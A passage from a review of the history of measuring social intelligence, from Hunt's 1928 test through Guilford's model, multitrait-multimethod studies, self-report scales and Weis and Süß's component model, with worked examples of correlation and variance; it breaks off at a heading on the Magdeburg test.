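Moss and Hunt define social intelligence in terms of behavior, but most of their test concerns understanding. This mismatch still appears in AI research, where Li and colleagues cite Hunt's 1928 paper as an example of defining social intelligence by the ability to interact with people, and again for the use of verbal and nonverbal cues to understand them. Both citations are reasonable, because the definition supports the first and the subtests support the second.

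### How Hunt tried to validate it

In "The Measurement of Social Intelligence" (1928), Hunt checked the test by comparing people's scores with signs of social success in everyday life. Kihlstrom and Cantor report that scores were related to adults' occupational status, the number of extracurricular activities that college students pursued, and supervisors' ratings of how well employees got along with people. Hunt took this as evidence that the test worked.

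A test of something other than social intelligence could also have passed these checks. People in high-status occupations have usually had more schooling, which helps with any written examination. Students who join many clubs may be good with people, but they may also just enjoy company or have free evenings. A socially skilled student who works nights will join few clubs. Kihlstrom and Cantor note that psychologists went on to argue about whether a test of social intelligence should be related to sociability at all, since sociable people are not always good with others and some of the most perceptive people prefer to stay at home.

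Supervisors' ratings are the best of Hunt's measures because they concern exactly what she and Moss had defined. But they have a weakness that Thorndike had described in another 1920 paper. He found that when army officers rated their men on intelligence, physique, leadership and character, the ratings were too closely related to be accurate. An officer who thought well of a man tended to rate him highly on everything, a tendency that became known as the halo effect. A supervisor impressed by an employee's clear reports may also say that the employee gets along well with people, and the rating will then correlate with any test on which clear writers do well.

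### The overlap with verbal ability

Hunt's own data pointed to this problem. Total scores on her social intelligence test correlated .54 with scores on the George Washington University Mental Alertness Test, an early intelligence test. Weis and Süß report that later studies found correlations with verbal intelligence as high as .70. These two correlations correspond to shared variance of 29 percent (.54²) and 49 percent (.70²).

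If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .54 means that about 68 of every 100 people in the top half on mental alertness are also in the top half on social intelligence. That number would be about 75 at a correlation of .70, and 50 with no correlation. An employer who already had the mental alertness scores would therefore learn something new about many applicants from the social test, but at .70 much of the result would be predictable from those scores.

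A correlation of .54 does not by itself invalidate a test, because abilities are often related and bright people may learn social rules faster. The test's validity also depends on whether any of the other 71 percent of the variance reflects social ability. Some of it must be error, and some may come from things like memory for faces or familiarity with American jokes. Agreement with other measures of social intelligence would be a good sign, but Weis and Süß found no evidence of it. The test thus did badly on both convergent and discriminant validity.

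Hunt's outside measures could have helped if she had compared people of equal mental alertness. An invented example shows why. Say the social test correlates .35 with supervisors' ratings, the mental alertness test correlates .40 with the same ratings, and the two tests correlate .54 with each other. The partial correlation estimates how closely social scores and ratings would be related among people with the same alertness score:

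(.35 − .54 × .40) / √((1 − .54²) × (1 − .40²)) = .17

The social test appears to account for about 12 percent of the variance in supervisors' ratings (.35²), but only 3 percent (.17²) once mental alertness is held constant. The raw correlation alone does not determine how much is left, and much more might have been left if the correlations with mental alertness had been different.

Edward Thorndike's son Robert carried out the most direct study of the overlap. He noted that critics had already complained about the social intelligence test's low correlation with other tests. In 1936 he put the subtests of the social intelligence test and the mental alertness test into one factor analysis. Kihlstrom and Cantor report that the social subtests loaded highly on the same general factor as the mental alertness subtests, rather than on a factor of their own, as would be expected if social intelligence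 were distinct.

A year later, Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein reviewed the attempts to measure social intelligence. They concluded that the George Washington test depended so heavily on working with words and ideas that differences in social intelligence were "swamped by differences in abstract intelligence". This criticism of the test allows that differences in social intelligence may still exist, and that a test with less reading might reveal them.

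In 1939, Herbert Woodrow analyzed the social intelligence test in a much larger battery of 52 mental tests and again found no separate social factor. The large number of tests does little to strengthen this evidence. A social factor can appear only if several of the tests require social ability and do not all share some other demand, such as reading. Nearly all the social questions were printed sentences, so adding dozens of arithmetic and vocabulary tests did nothing to separate social judgment from reading.

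Weis and Süß explain the overlap by citing Schneider, Ackerman and Kanfer (1996), who found that social tasks come to resemble academic ones when the material is unfamiliar, when it contradicts what people expect, and when the task is highly structured. Written social tests tend to have all three features. A dinner guest sees a face, hears a tone and notices an awkward silence more or less at once, whereas someone taking a written test reads about the scene one word at a time, has never met the people in it, and must choose from four answers. The reader has to construct the situation before judging it, which is much the same work as a comprehension exercise.

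The test still remained in use for decades. Researchers compared its scores with ratings of social traits, personality questionnaires and the army's wartime intelligence test. In *History, Her Story*, Landy describes social intelligence research from 1920 to the early 1960s as largely a "mindless" hunt for anything that correlated with a popular but badly conceived test. That is harsh on Robert Thorndike, who was asking the right question. It is fairer to the field as a whole, which kept collecting correlations for one test when it could have built another that met Edward Thorndike's original requirements.

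### Vernon's wide definition

The British psychologist Philip Vernon defined social intelligence more broadly than Moss and Hunt. In a 1933 paper on what makes someone a good judge of personality, he included the ability to get along with people in general, ease in society, knowledge of social matters, responsiveness to other members of a group, and insight into the passing moods or lasting traits of strangers. Weis and Süß point out that, of the definitions they review, only Thorndike's and Vernon's cover both understanding people and behaving well among them. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* cites the two together for the same reason.

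Vernon's list better describes what people usually mean by being good with others. It also separates things that Moss and Hunt treated as one. A diplomat may know who should sit next to whom at dinner but be stiff in conversation, and a bartender may get along with everybody but often misjudge them. Vernon restricts insight to strangers, which makes sense in a paper about judging personality because a judge who already knows the person has an unfair advantage. The restriction is odd in a general definition, since most people spend more of their lives with family and colleagues.

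The disadvantage is that the parts can work against each other. Someone who is very responsive to a group may pick up its mood at once and then be carried along by it. On a jury, such a person would get along well with the other eleven but might be the last to notice that they were wrong. Vernon's definition also does not specify how much each part should count, so two researchers could test all five abilities in the same people and disagree about who is the most socially intelligent. Moss and Hunt's shorter definition avoids this problem, but their test had five parts, and adding up the scores allowed a good memory for faces to make up for poor judgment.

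### Is it just general intelligence?

David Wechsler, who created the most widely used intelligence scales for adults, wrote in 1958 that "social intelligence is just general intelligence applied to social situations". He accepted that one of his subtests, in which people arrange cartoon pictures to tell a story, might reflect an understanding of social situations, but he saw no need for a second kind of intelligence to explain it.

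The George Washington results seem to support Wechsler, but a common objection is that the correlations are too low. If social intelligence were just general intelligence applied to people, scores on good tests of the two should be almost identical, yet even the highest correlation for the George Washington test leaves 51 percent of the variance unexplained. The strength of this objection depends on how reliable the tests were. The table applies the correction for unreliability from the first section, using two assumed reliabilities for the social test and a reliability of .90 for the intelligence test. The lower assumed value, .63, is the average that Bryan and Mayer found for social intelligence tests in general.

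| Observed correlation | Corrected, if the social test's reliability is .90 | Corrected, if it is .63 |
|---|---|---|
| .54 (29% shared) | .60 (36% shared) | .72 (51% shared) |
| .70 (49% shared) | .78 (60% shared) | .93 (86% shared) |

The reply holds up fairly well under either assumption if we use Hunt's figure of .54, since 64 or 49 percent of the variance is still unexplained. If the correlation is .70 and the social test is unreliable, very little variance is left unexplained, and Wechsler looks right. Even then, the result would show only that this particular written test measured general intelligence, not how the same people behaved at a party.

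Tests of behavior are more of a problem for Wechsler's view. Weis and Süß describe a 1984 study in which Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward had people play a doctor interviewing a patient and scored their performance. The scores had few substantial correlations with academic intelligence, and some of those were negative. This is difficult to explain if handling the interview only requires applying general intelligence.

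Wechsler could answer that intelligence has to be "applied" to people, and that a brilliant person with no interest in others, little practice with them or a bad temper will apply it to something else. This is plausible and would explain low correlations between intelligence and social skill without a separate social ability. But it also makes his objection very hard to test, because any gap between the two can count as a failure to apply the intelligence. It also doesn't help a company much when it is choosing a foreman and wants to know who will be good with the workers. A brilliant mechanic who never applies his intelligence to people will fail at the job for the reason Thorndike gave in 1920.

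The 2019 handbook chapter still treats the question as open, although according to Landy most serious specialists in psychological measurement, including Robert Thorndike, Cronbach and Wechsler, had dismissed social intelligence by 1960. The main exception was J. P. Guilford, who was about to test it with photographs and cartoons instead of paragraphs.

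## Guilford's thirty abilities and the dispute over a separate intelligence

From 1942 to 1945, J. P. Guilford directed research for the US Army Air Corps on tests for choosing pilots, bombardiers and navigators. The National Academy of Sciences' short biography *Joy Paul Guilford* (2024) reports that he had always believed in many fairly independent mental abilities, and that by the end of the war he and his colleagues had identified about 25 of them with factor analysis. In the 1950s, at the University of Southern California, he organized such abilities into a model that also predicted undiscovered ones. In 1958 he added a place for social intelligence because Thorndike and others had written about it, although he had no tests of it at the time.

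### How the model arrives at thirty

Guilford's model, the Structure of Intellect, describes any mental act by what a person does with information (the operation), what kind of information it is (the content) and what form the information takes (the product). Guilford and Hoepfner's *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966* defines five operations. Cognition is recognizing or understanding something, and memory is retaining it. Divergent production is generating many different ideas, while convergent production is finding the one best or conventionally accepted answer. Evaluation is judging whether something is correct, suitable or desirable.

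Guilford distinguishes four kinds of content. Figural content is what we perceive directly, such as shapes. Symbolic content consists of letters, digits and other signs considered apart from their meaning, and semantic content is the meaning itself. Behavioral content is "essentially non-verbal" information about the moods, intentions, desires and thoughts of other people and ourselves. Each kind of content can take the form of any of six products, which range from single items to predictions.

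Each ability in the model combines one of 5 operations, one of 4 contents and one of 6 products, which gives 120 abilities. The 30 abilities with behavioral content (5 operations × 6 products) make up social intelligence. Suppose a colleague's jaw tightens during a meeting. Recognizing that she is irritated is cognition of a behavioral unit. Remembering her irritation the next day is memory for the same unit, and judging whether it was reasonable is evaluation.

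Guilford's group built tests for two of the five operations, cognition (understanding people) and divergent production (finding ways to deal with them).

| Product | Understanding people (cognition) | Dealing with people (divergent production) |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Understand a single expression, such as a face | Show an inner state through behavior |
| Classes | See what different expressions have in common | Create recognizable categories of behavior |
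| Relations | Understand how two people relate to each other | Do something that bears on what another person is doing |
| Systems | Follow a social situation or a sequence of events | Keep an exchange with another person going |
| Transformations | Reinterpret a gesture or remark so that its significance changes | Alter an expression or a series of expressions |
| Implications | Predict what will follow from a situation | Predict many possible outcomes |

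Guilford's model is much more precise than Thorndike's definition, and a test maker can use it to decide what to build next. But the model gets its thirty abilities by multiplication, and people may not differ in thirty ways. If people who are good at reading single faces are always equally good at seeing what several faces have in common, the model has two names for one ability. Guilford needed data to show that the abilities were distinct.

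### Tests made of faces and cartoons

Maureen O'Sullivan and Richard de Mille built 23 tests of behavioral cognition from photographs, drawings, cartoons and sound recordings. In one, Expression Grouping, people look at three expressions that have something in common, such as a clenched fist, a glare and bared teeth, and choose a fourth that belongs with them.

Each item in the Missing Cartoons test is a comic strip with one panel left blank. Test takers choose which of four drawings fits what the characters think and feel. In an invented example, a man proudly brings home a large dog, and his wife looks horrified. The next panel is blank, and in the last one the dog is asleep on her lap.

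Social Translations is the only verbal test that Weis and Süß describe from the two published sets. The test-taker reads a remark that one person makes to another, then chooses which of three other pairs of people would give the same remark a different meaning. For example, a mother might say "Be careful on your way home" to her son. The words mean much the same from a teacher to a pupil or a nurse to a patient, but from a gangster to a witness they are a threat.

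The group mostly avoided words because Guilford had defined behavioral information as essentially nonverbal, and because the George Washington test had shown how easily a written social test turns into a reading test. Pictures do not fully solve the problem, since Guilford and Hoepfner acknowledge that meaningful pictures often convey semantic information too. They classify a test of putting a scrambled comic strip in order as semantic, but Missing Cartoons as behavioral. Both tests require people to follow a story in pictures, so the boundary between social and general understanding depends on how much of the story is about feelings.

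The pictures also had to make sense on their own. Hoepfner (1973), in *The Validity of Tests of Social Intelligence*, describes the tests as "situation free" and based on stereotypical behavior. A test maker could therefore give everyone the same faces without explaining whose they were, but this left out the relationships and circumstances that Hovy and Yang consider essential to meaning. For example, a glare is not a sign of anger when it comes from an opponent in a staring contest. Cost was another constraint. In a piece published alongside Landy's, O'Sullivan recalls that videotaping was clumsy and expensive, and that good photographic reproduction was very expensive too.

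### What the group found, and what it left untested

In their main study, published in 1965, O'Sullivan, Guilford and de Mille gave 306 students the 23 social tests and 24 measures of other abilities. Factor analysis produced 22 factors, six of which matched the six kinds of behavioral cognition in the table. In 1966, O'Sullivan and Guilford reported that the tests did not correlate substantially with general intellectual ability. After forty years of disappointing results with the George Washington test, these tests seemed to measure a social intelligence that was not just verbal ability.

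The design's strengths were that it had nearly four tests per factor (23 tests for six factors) and that some tests used different materials to measure the same ability. Missing Pictures, for instance, works like Missing Cartoons but uses photographs, so a factor shared by the two is unlikely to be just a knack for cartoons. However, Kihlstrom and Cantor describe the statistical method as one that keeps factors uncorrelated, so the separateness of the six abilities was partly built into the analysis. The study is therefore better evidence that the tests fell into groups than that the groups were independent.

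The tests also measured only how well people understand others. *Measuring Creative Social Intelligence* (Hendricks and colleagues, 1969) tested 252 students on the six divergent abilities, which concern coping with other people. Kihlstrom and Cantor report that these abilities were largely independent of those for understanding people. If so, a company that chose its foremen by how well they read faces would learn little about how many ways they could think of to handle a difficult worker.

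Divergent production, however, is the ability to think of many varied responses, not to choose a good one. A man whose partner is angry with him could do well on a test of it by thinking of ten replies in a minute, even if nine of them would make things worse. In Guilford's model, choosing the best reply is convergent production, and judging whether a reply is suitable is evaluation. His group never produced tests for either of these in the social domain, or for social memory, which left 18 of the 30 abilities untested, including the ones closest to what Thorndike meant by acting wisely.

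Hoepfner reports that the group developed four types of performance tests that required no writing or answer sheets and tried them on 30 people. But Weis and Süß found that hardly anyone took this line of research further. O'Sullivan attributes this partly to her own wish to get on with her life. She also says that computers filled buildings at the time, programs could handle about 30 variables at once, and psychologists were more interested in visible behavior than in hidden abilities. She recalls that in 1970 Cronbach, an earlier critic, accepted that at least one of the social factors was clearly unique.

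### The overlap with IQ returns

Later studies were less encouraging. Hoepfner, who had worked with Guilford, concluded from two validation studies that people with high verbal intelligence did not need social intelligence to do well on the tests. Some people with lower verbal intelligence also scored very high, which suggests that there are two ways to find the right answer. A perceptive person may see at once which face belongs in a group, and a clever one may work it out by eliminating the alternatives. If both methods work, it is impossible to tell from the score alone which one a person used.

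Hoepfner also describes a study at a junior college in which scores on the understanding tests correlated about .50 with course grades. The scores and grades therefore shared about 25 percent of their variance, which is good for a test meant to predict grades but a problem for one meant to measure something other than academic ability. In 1991, Riggio, Messamer and Throckmorton compared four of Guilford's tests with a vocabulary test and a questionnaire about social skills. The four tests had almost no correlation with how people rated their own social skills, but they shared a factor with vocabulary even though most of the words had been removed from them.

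Some picture tests separated social from academic intelligence more clearly. In a test by Barnes and Sternberg, people judged from photographs whether a man and a woman were a real couple or strangers posing together. Scores were related to self-reported social competence but not significantly to academic intelligence. The test also doesn't need anyone to decide the right answers, because whether two people are a couple is a matter of fact. An earlier study of a similar test, by Sternberg and Smith, did not find such a clear separation, so nonverbal material seems to help but doesn't guarantee one.

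### Keating against Ford and Tisak

In 1978, Keating compared three written tests of social intelligence with three tests of academic intelligence. The social tests correlated no more closely with one another than with the academic tests, and factor analysis found no coherent social factor. Keating concluded that the supposed domain of social intelligence "lacks empirical coherency". The social tests were also no better than the academic ones at predicting how well people functioned socially. This last result is weaker than it sounds because, according to Kang and colleagues, Keating measured social functioning with a Social Maturity Index from a personality questionnaire, rather than by observing how the students dealt with other people.

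Five years later, Ford and Tisak studied more than 600 students and came to the opposite conclusion. They collected ratings of social skill from the students and from others, and had judges rate each student's behavior in an interview. The judges considered whether students spoke effectively, responded appropriately to questions and used suitable gestures and expressions. The social measures correlated more with each other than with academic ability and formed a separate factor.

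The social measures explained 18 percent of the variance in interview behavior (a correlation of about .42), and the academic measures explained 13 percent (about .36). If each percentage is what one set of measures predicts alone, the two sets together must explain at least 18 percent, so the social measures add at least five percentage points to what the academic measures predict. That gain is real but modest, and some of it is unsurprising, because people rating a student's social skill probably remember earlier conversations with that student, which are a reasonable guide to how the student will behave in the next one.

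Testing people on videotaped behavior may not solve the problem. Stricker (1983), in *Interpersonal Competence, Social Intelligence, and General Ability*, showed college students videotaped scenes between a boss and a subordinate. The students had to reply to the subordinate in the boss's place and describe what was going on. The accuracy of their descriptions correlated with general ability, but the effectiveness of their replies did not correlate with any of the five factors in the analysis, which included age, sex and how far the student sat from the screen. Stricker concluded that it was impossible to determine what the replies measured. A low correlation with IQ is therefore not enough to show that a test measures a separate social intelligence, because a score that correlates with nothing would also have a low correlation with IQ.

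### How the method can decide the answer

Keating used written tests for social intelligence, whereas Ford and Tisak relied heavily on ratings. Kang and colleagues point out that the few early studies that found a separate social intelligence measured social and academic ability in different ways. Nobody could tell whether the difference in scores came from the abilities or the methods.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true correlation between social and academic ability is .5, every measure loads .6 on the ability it is meant to measure, and every written test also loads .5 on skill at written tests. The correlation between two measures is then the part due to ability plus the part due to a shared method.

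| Pair of measures | Due to ability | Due to method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written social test and observed social behavior | .6 × .6 = .36 | 0 | .36 |
| Written social test and written academic test | .6 × .6 × .5 = .18 | .5 × .5 = .25 | .43 |
| Observed social behavior and written academic test | .6 × .6 × .5 = .18 | 0 | .18 |

Two researchers can study the same people and reach opposite conclusions, even though the true correlation between social and academic intelligence is .5 in both cases. One uses the written social test, finds that it correlates more closely with the academic test (.43) than with social behavior (.36), and may conclude that social intelligence is just academic ability. The other observes behavior, finds a correlation of only .18 with the academic test, and concludes that social intelligence is separate.

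Marlowe's 1986 study is a real example of this problem. He wanted to show that social intelligence has several parts and is independent of academic intelligence. Using self-report questionnaires, he found five factors: prosocial attitudes, social skills, empathy skills, emotionality and social anxiety. Their correlations with tests of academic ability were close to zero, which Marlowe took as evidence of independence. But the questionnaires measured how people see themselves, not what they can do, as a test does. Similarly, a low correlation between people's ratings of their own arithmetic and their scores on a vocabulary test would be weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated, because many people misjudge their arithmetic.

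A 1990 study by Brown and Anthony shows this even more clearly. They combined tests of academic ability with people's ratings of their own behavior and personality and with ratings by peers. Factor analysis grouped the scores by source, with one factor for the tests, one for the self-ratings and one for the peer ratings. A student might, for example, rate herself as charming while her peers rate her as shy.

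### Separating ability from method

Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure each attribute in several ways. Psychologists studying social intelligence did not apply it thoroughly until the 1990s. By then they could combine it with confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance a model of which ability and which method should influence each score, then check how closely the correlations it implies match the observed ones. If a model that merges two abilities into one fits just as well, the data give no reason to treat them as separate.

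*A Multitrait-Multimethod Study of Academic and Social Intelligence in College Students* (Wong and colleagues, 1995) reports two such studies. The first assessed 134 female students on academic intelligence, social perception, and behavior in a video-recorded first meeting with a man. The measures included verbal tests, picture tests (one of them Guilford's Expression Grouping), self-ratings, and ratings by others.

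The best model kept the three abilities separate, but social perception correlated .67 with academic intelligence (45 percent shared variance) and only .54 with social behavior (29 percent). Even with method effects removed, reading people was more closely related to academic ability than to handling a conversation well. Understanding and behavior were still related, a better result than Stricker had obtained.

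The second study tested 227 men and women on social perception, social insight and social knowledge (for example, spotting mistakes of etiquette in drawings). Reviewers have described the result differently. Weis and Süß report that insight and knowledge were separable from academic intelligence, but that perception was not separable from insight. Kang and colleagues, two of whom (Day and Meara) had also worked on the original study, say that insight merged with "social inference", and they count the study among the strongest evidence that social intelligence is distinct.

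Wong and colleagues write in their own summary that all three kinds of understanding can be told apart, but they claim adequate validity for only two, knowledge and perception. The simplest reading is that perception and insight were one ability, which the reviewers labeled differently. Wong and colleagues also warn that, in both studies, tests meant to measure the same kind of social understanding correlated only weakly. Both reviews omit this warning. The results therefore support a distinction between social and academic ability, but they do not show that researchers had good tests of the social abilities. The students also attended a highly selective university, so they probably differed less in academic ability than people in general. This may have made social and academic ability look more separate than they are.

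Jones and Day (1997) distinguished knowing social facts from interpreting unfamiliar situations flexibly. To test flexibility, they showed people short, ambiguous film clips or written scenes and asked for as many interpretations as possible. For example, someone who saw a woman leave a restaurant table in a hurry might suggest that she was ill, offended or late for a train. Flexibility was related to academic problem solving but could be separated from it, whereas social knowledge could not.

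This may not contradict Wong and colleagues' finding that social knowledge was distinct, because the two teams measured social knowledge differently. Jones and Day used Expression Grouping and Social Translations, the two tests that Wong and colleagues had used in their second study to measure social perception. Anyone adding up the evidence for a particular ability therefore has to check what people did in each test, not just what the ability was called.

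In *Social and academic intelligences*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2000) tested 169 university students on social knowledge, social inference and two kinds of academic intelligence, one based on learned knowledge and one on solving new problems, and found that all four were distinguishable. They then asked whether social knowledge and social inference belonged to one broader social intelligence. A model with a general social factor fitted the data, but the loading of each social ability on that factor was only .50 or .37, depending on the version of the model. A general social intelligence, if there was one, therefore accounted for only 25 or 14 percent of the variance in each ability.

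The correlation between broad social intelligence and broad academic intelligence was .37, but a model that set it to zero did not fit significantly worse. Kang and colleagues see this as a problem because, by some standards, an ability counts as an intelligence only if it correlates at least modestly with other intelligences. Critics can say that social intelligence isn't an intelligence if the correlation is zero, or, with Wechsler, that it is general intelligence applied to people if the correlation is very high. A correlation of .37 would avoid both objections, but with 169 students the researchers could not confidently rule out zero.

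Across these three papers, correlations between different social abilities ranged from .30 to .63, and those between social and academic abilities from .13 to .79. The ranges overlap so much that the correlations alone would support Keating. The evidence that the abilities are separate comes from attempts to merge them in statistical models. Kang and colleagues count these attempts across Wong's two studies and the one by Jones and Day. Merging social abilities with each other worked in only one of six attempts, and merging a social ability with an academic one worked in one of four. None of the three models that used a single ability for everything fitted the data.

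### Many studies together

Bryan and Mayer's pooled analysis covers far more people but doesn't separate ability from method in the same way. They grouped social, emotional and personal intelligence (reasoning about personality) as "people-centered" abilities. After correction for unreliability, these correlated .43 with one another on average and .29 with abilities concerning things, such as numbers and shapes. This clear difference supports the idea that reasoning about people is partly separate from reasoning about things.

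Social intelligence contributes little to that result, however. Tests of it correlated only .33 with each other, compared with .50 for tests of emotional intelligence. They correlated at least as strongly with vocabulary and general knowledge, between .35 and .41. When Bryan and Mayer ran an exploratory factor analysis, social intelligence grouped with reading and writing instead of with emotional and personal intelligence. That grouping is tentative because the link with reading and writing came from a single correlation, but Hunt had found the same overlap in 1928. The case for a separate ability to reason about people has become stronger, but the tests labelled "social intelligence" remain among the weakest evidence for it.

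There is even less evidence about how people behave. Kang and colleagues found only a handful of studies that checked whether scores on social tests were related to socially competent behavior. The best results, those of Ford and Tisak and of Wong and colleagues, come from an interview and a first meeting with a stranger. Both are short, polite occasions when people try to make a good impression, and someone who does well in them may still be a bad listener at home or a foreman whose workers keep leaving. The studies support the existence of several social abilities, partly separable from academic ability and from one another, but they give little reason to expect that someone who scores well on a test such as Expression Grouping will treat people well.

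## Later definitions: social knowledge, self-report and component abilities

In 1987, Nancy Cantor and John Kihlstrom defined social intelligence as a person's fund of knowledge about the social world. Under this definition, the still unsettled dispute over whether social intelligence is a separate intelligence matters much less. In their later handbook chapter, Kihlstrom and Cantor explain that "intelligence" usually means the ability to learn and reason, but in the name of the Central Intelligence Agency it means a body of information. On this view, people can judge someone's social intelligence partly by what that person knows about the social world, much as they judge a spy agency partly by what it knows about the countries it deals with.

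### Knowledge for a particular life

In the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence, Social*, Elena Grigorenko summarizes the two kinds of knowledge involved. Declarative knowledge consists of general concepts, such as what shy people are like, and memories of particular events, such as an argument at a sister's wedding. Procedural knowledge consists of the rules and skills people need to apply declarative knowledge, for example to work out why somebody did something or whether to trust them. Knowing that a brother resents advice is declarative, while knowing how to mention a good plumber without seeming to advise him is procedural.

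People use this knowledge to work on what Cantor and Kihlstrom call life tasks, the problems of social life that people set themselves or that others impose on them. A memory for hundreds of names would greatly help someone running for mayor but hardly help someone who has moved to a new city and wants a few close friends. To combine a person's social knowledge into a single score, a psychologist would have to decide how much weight to give each piece, which depends on that person's life tasks. Grigorenko concludes that, under this definition, social intelligence is high or low only from the person's own point of view.

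The knowledge view avoids two old problems. Wechsler's objection is much weaker against it, because knowing one's brother is different from knowing algebra, even if the same general intelligence helped with learning both. The view also needs no answer key. However, it provides no way to compare people, which is what most users of a test want to do. Kihlstrom and Cantor themselves write that assessing social intelligence is important in diagnosing intellectual disability and autism, and a clinician can hardly do that without some common standard.

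Letting people judge their own success is also awkward when their life tasks involve someone else. A father may believe he has handled his children well when no one else in the family agrees, and Thorndike's confidence man would presumably judge himself fully successful.

Some researchers have scored social knowledge anyway. Weis and Süß describe a 2002 study by Lee, Day, Meara and Maxwell, who used open questions because Cantor and Kihlstrom considered these closer to real social problems than questions with one correct answer. Participants described someone who fitted a role, such as a friend of their own sex, and celebrities such as Oprah Winfrey from photographs. The score was the number of different characteristics they mentioned, which rewards people who write a lot, even if their descriptions are inaccurate.

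### What ordinary people mean by it

Because psychologists could not agree on a definition of social intelligence, Kosmitzki and John (1993), in *The implicit use of explicit conceptions of social intelligence*, studied what non-psychologists understand by the term. In their first study, people judged how central each of 18 possible components was to social intelligence, with considerable agreement. The most central components included understanding others and knowing social rules, as well as dealing with people and adapting socially. In the second study, people described a peer they liked or disliked, and these components formed a single factor in the descriptions.

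The single factor is surprising, because Guilford's group had found that understanding people and finding ways to deal with them were largely independent. The halo effect may partly explain it, since people were describing someone they liked or disliked, but it cannot explain everything, because social influence and social memory formed separate factors. People apparently think that someone can be good at getting their way, or at remembering names, without being especially socially intelligent. Thorndike might have disagreed about influence, since managing people was half of his definition.

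Kang and colleagues list seven components from this research, including being warm and caring. Warmth is not obviously an ability, because an ability is what people can do when they try, while warmth is closer to how they tend to treat others when nobody is testing them. Many people can seem warm briefly when they know they are being tested. Including warmth has the advantage of excluding manipulators who understand people well but don't care about them. However, a perceptive but cold person can then get the same total score as a kind but obtuse one.

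Other psychologists had already included moral elements in their definitions. Marlowe's five factors included prosocial attitudes, and in 1989 Stephen Greenspan listed moral judgment among the parts of social insight. Greenspan wanted diagnoses of intellectual disability to depend on how people manage in everyday life as well as on general intelligence. Moral judgment is easier to test as an ability than warmth is, because people can reason well or badly about whether a promise was broken, though those who reason well may still break promises.

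Kosmitzki and John's results are good evidence of what people mean by "social intelligence". But people can agree on which qualities the term covers even if those qualities seldom occur together, so finding out whether they do requires measuring them.

### The Tromsø questionnaire

Silvera, Martinussen and Dahl (2001), in *The Tromsø Social Intelligence Scale, a self‐report measure of social intelligence*, tried to make social intelligence quick and easy to measure. They attributed its limited use in research and in practice to "definitional problems", the difficulty of distinguishing it from related constructs, and the complexity of most existing measures. AI papers now cite them on the definitional problems.

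To define social intelligence, they asked professional psychologists how they interpreted the term and derived a definition that the psychologists could agree on. In a second study, they tested a large pool of statements and kept 21, which formed three factors. A third study confirmed that the result was stable.

PsyToolkit, a website for running psychological studies, reproduces the statements in English. People rate how well each one describes them, from 1 (extremely poorly) to 7 (extremely well). Each factor has seven statements, so scores for each factor range from 7 to 49.

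| Factor | Example statements |
|---|---|
| Social information processing | "I understand other peoples' feelings"; "I can predict other peoples' behavior" |
| Social skills | "I fit in easily in social situations"; "I frequently have problems finding good conversation topics" (reversed) |
| Social awareness | "I find people unpredictable" (reversed); "I have often hurt others without realizing it" (reversed) |

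For reversed statements, the score is 8 minus the rating, so strong disagreement earns 7 points. The questionnaire needs no photographs, actors or experts, and it covers behavior as well as understanding.

The questionnaire also relies on people to notice their own failures. Someone who often hurts others and never finds out will disagree with "I have often hurt others without realizing it" and score higher than a more perceptive person who realized the next day and apologized. The average scores that PsyToolkit gives for men and women are all above the midpoint of 28, which is consistent with people flattering themselves but does not prove that they do.

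More direct evidence that self-ratings can mislead comes from an exploratory study and a replication, with 927 people in all. Those who said their social skills were above average did worse on three tests of social skill than those who did not. The difference was about half a standard deviation, which would put the typical person who claimed to be above average at roughly the 30th percentile of the others. Weis and Süß also found no sign that questionnaire results agreed with tests of ability, and personality traits explained much of what people said about themselves. They allow that a questionnaire is a better guide to what people typically do than to the best they can do. That is an advantage if the question is how someone behaves at home.

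The three factors may also be partly a product of wording. All seven statements about information processing are worded positively, while all seven about awareness are worded negatively and reverse-scored. "I can predict other peoples' behavior" and "I find people unpredictable" are nearly opposites, yet they belong to different factors. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which would raise their processing scores and lower their awareness scores, and so help separate the two factors. *Can social intelligence be measured?* (2013) reports the same three factors among 328 people who took the English version. But the statements keep their positive or negative wording in translation, so this result cannot rule out an effect of wording.

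### Five abilities, with behavior as the outcome

In 2005, Weis and Süß returned to defining social intelligence as a set of abilities, but did not count behavior as part of it. Their model has five cognitive components, which AI researchers have since used in their own definition.

| Component | What it involves | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Social understanding | Interpreting what people say, do or show | Watch a video and judge whether someone is lying |
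| Social memory | Deliberately storing and recalling social information | Match names to faces studied earlier |
| Social perception | Noticing social information quickly, with little interpretation | Press a key as soon as two people make eye contact |
| Social creativity | Thinking of many different interpretations or solutions | List every explanation you can for an ambiguous scene |
| Social knowledge | Know-how that people cannot teach or put into words | Rate how well various actions would work in a problem at the office |

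In the model, these components affect social behavior, but so do mood, aims, personality, norms and the demands of the situation. A cashier may see that a customer is embarrassed about a declined card and know how to put the customer at ease, but be too tired after a double shift to try. This would show a lack of social intelligence under Moss and Hunt's definition, but in this model the cashier still has the ability and is too tired to use it.

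Martin Ford argued in 1994 that nobody can define social intelligence as a pure ability, because what counts as intelligent depends on the situation, on social values and on what the person is trying to do. Weis and Süß reply that the same complaint would apply to academic intelligence. A bored student may fail an algebra test, but psychologists do not conclude that boredom is part of mathematical ability. The comparison works better for understanding social situations than for acting in them. An algebra solution is correct whatever the student wants, but whether a joke at a tense meeting was clever depends on whether the joker wanted to calm people down or provoke them.

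Separating ability from behavior lets a test maker measure the cognitive parts without having to control test takers' moods. It also makes the model hard to refute, because if high scorers behave badly, one can always blame their aims or the situation, as Wechsler also could. Weis and Süß accept that their model does not show how the five components together produce socially intelligent behavior, and they doubt that all five are on the same level. Social knowledge, for instance, may improve understanding and perception, and it depends on culture.

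Some components also have less support than others. Weis and Süß support social memory partly by citing Kosmitzki and John, who found a social memory factor, but one that was independent of the components people considered most central.

In a first test of the model, Weis and Süß measured understanding, memory and knowledge with text, pictures and video. The three formed separate factors, with correlations between .42 and .50. The knowledge factor is the least convincing because its only measure was a tacit knowledge questionnaire for managers, which the researchers divided into three parts. Those parts may have correlated simply because they came from the same questionnaire.

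### The Magdeburg test

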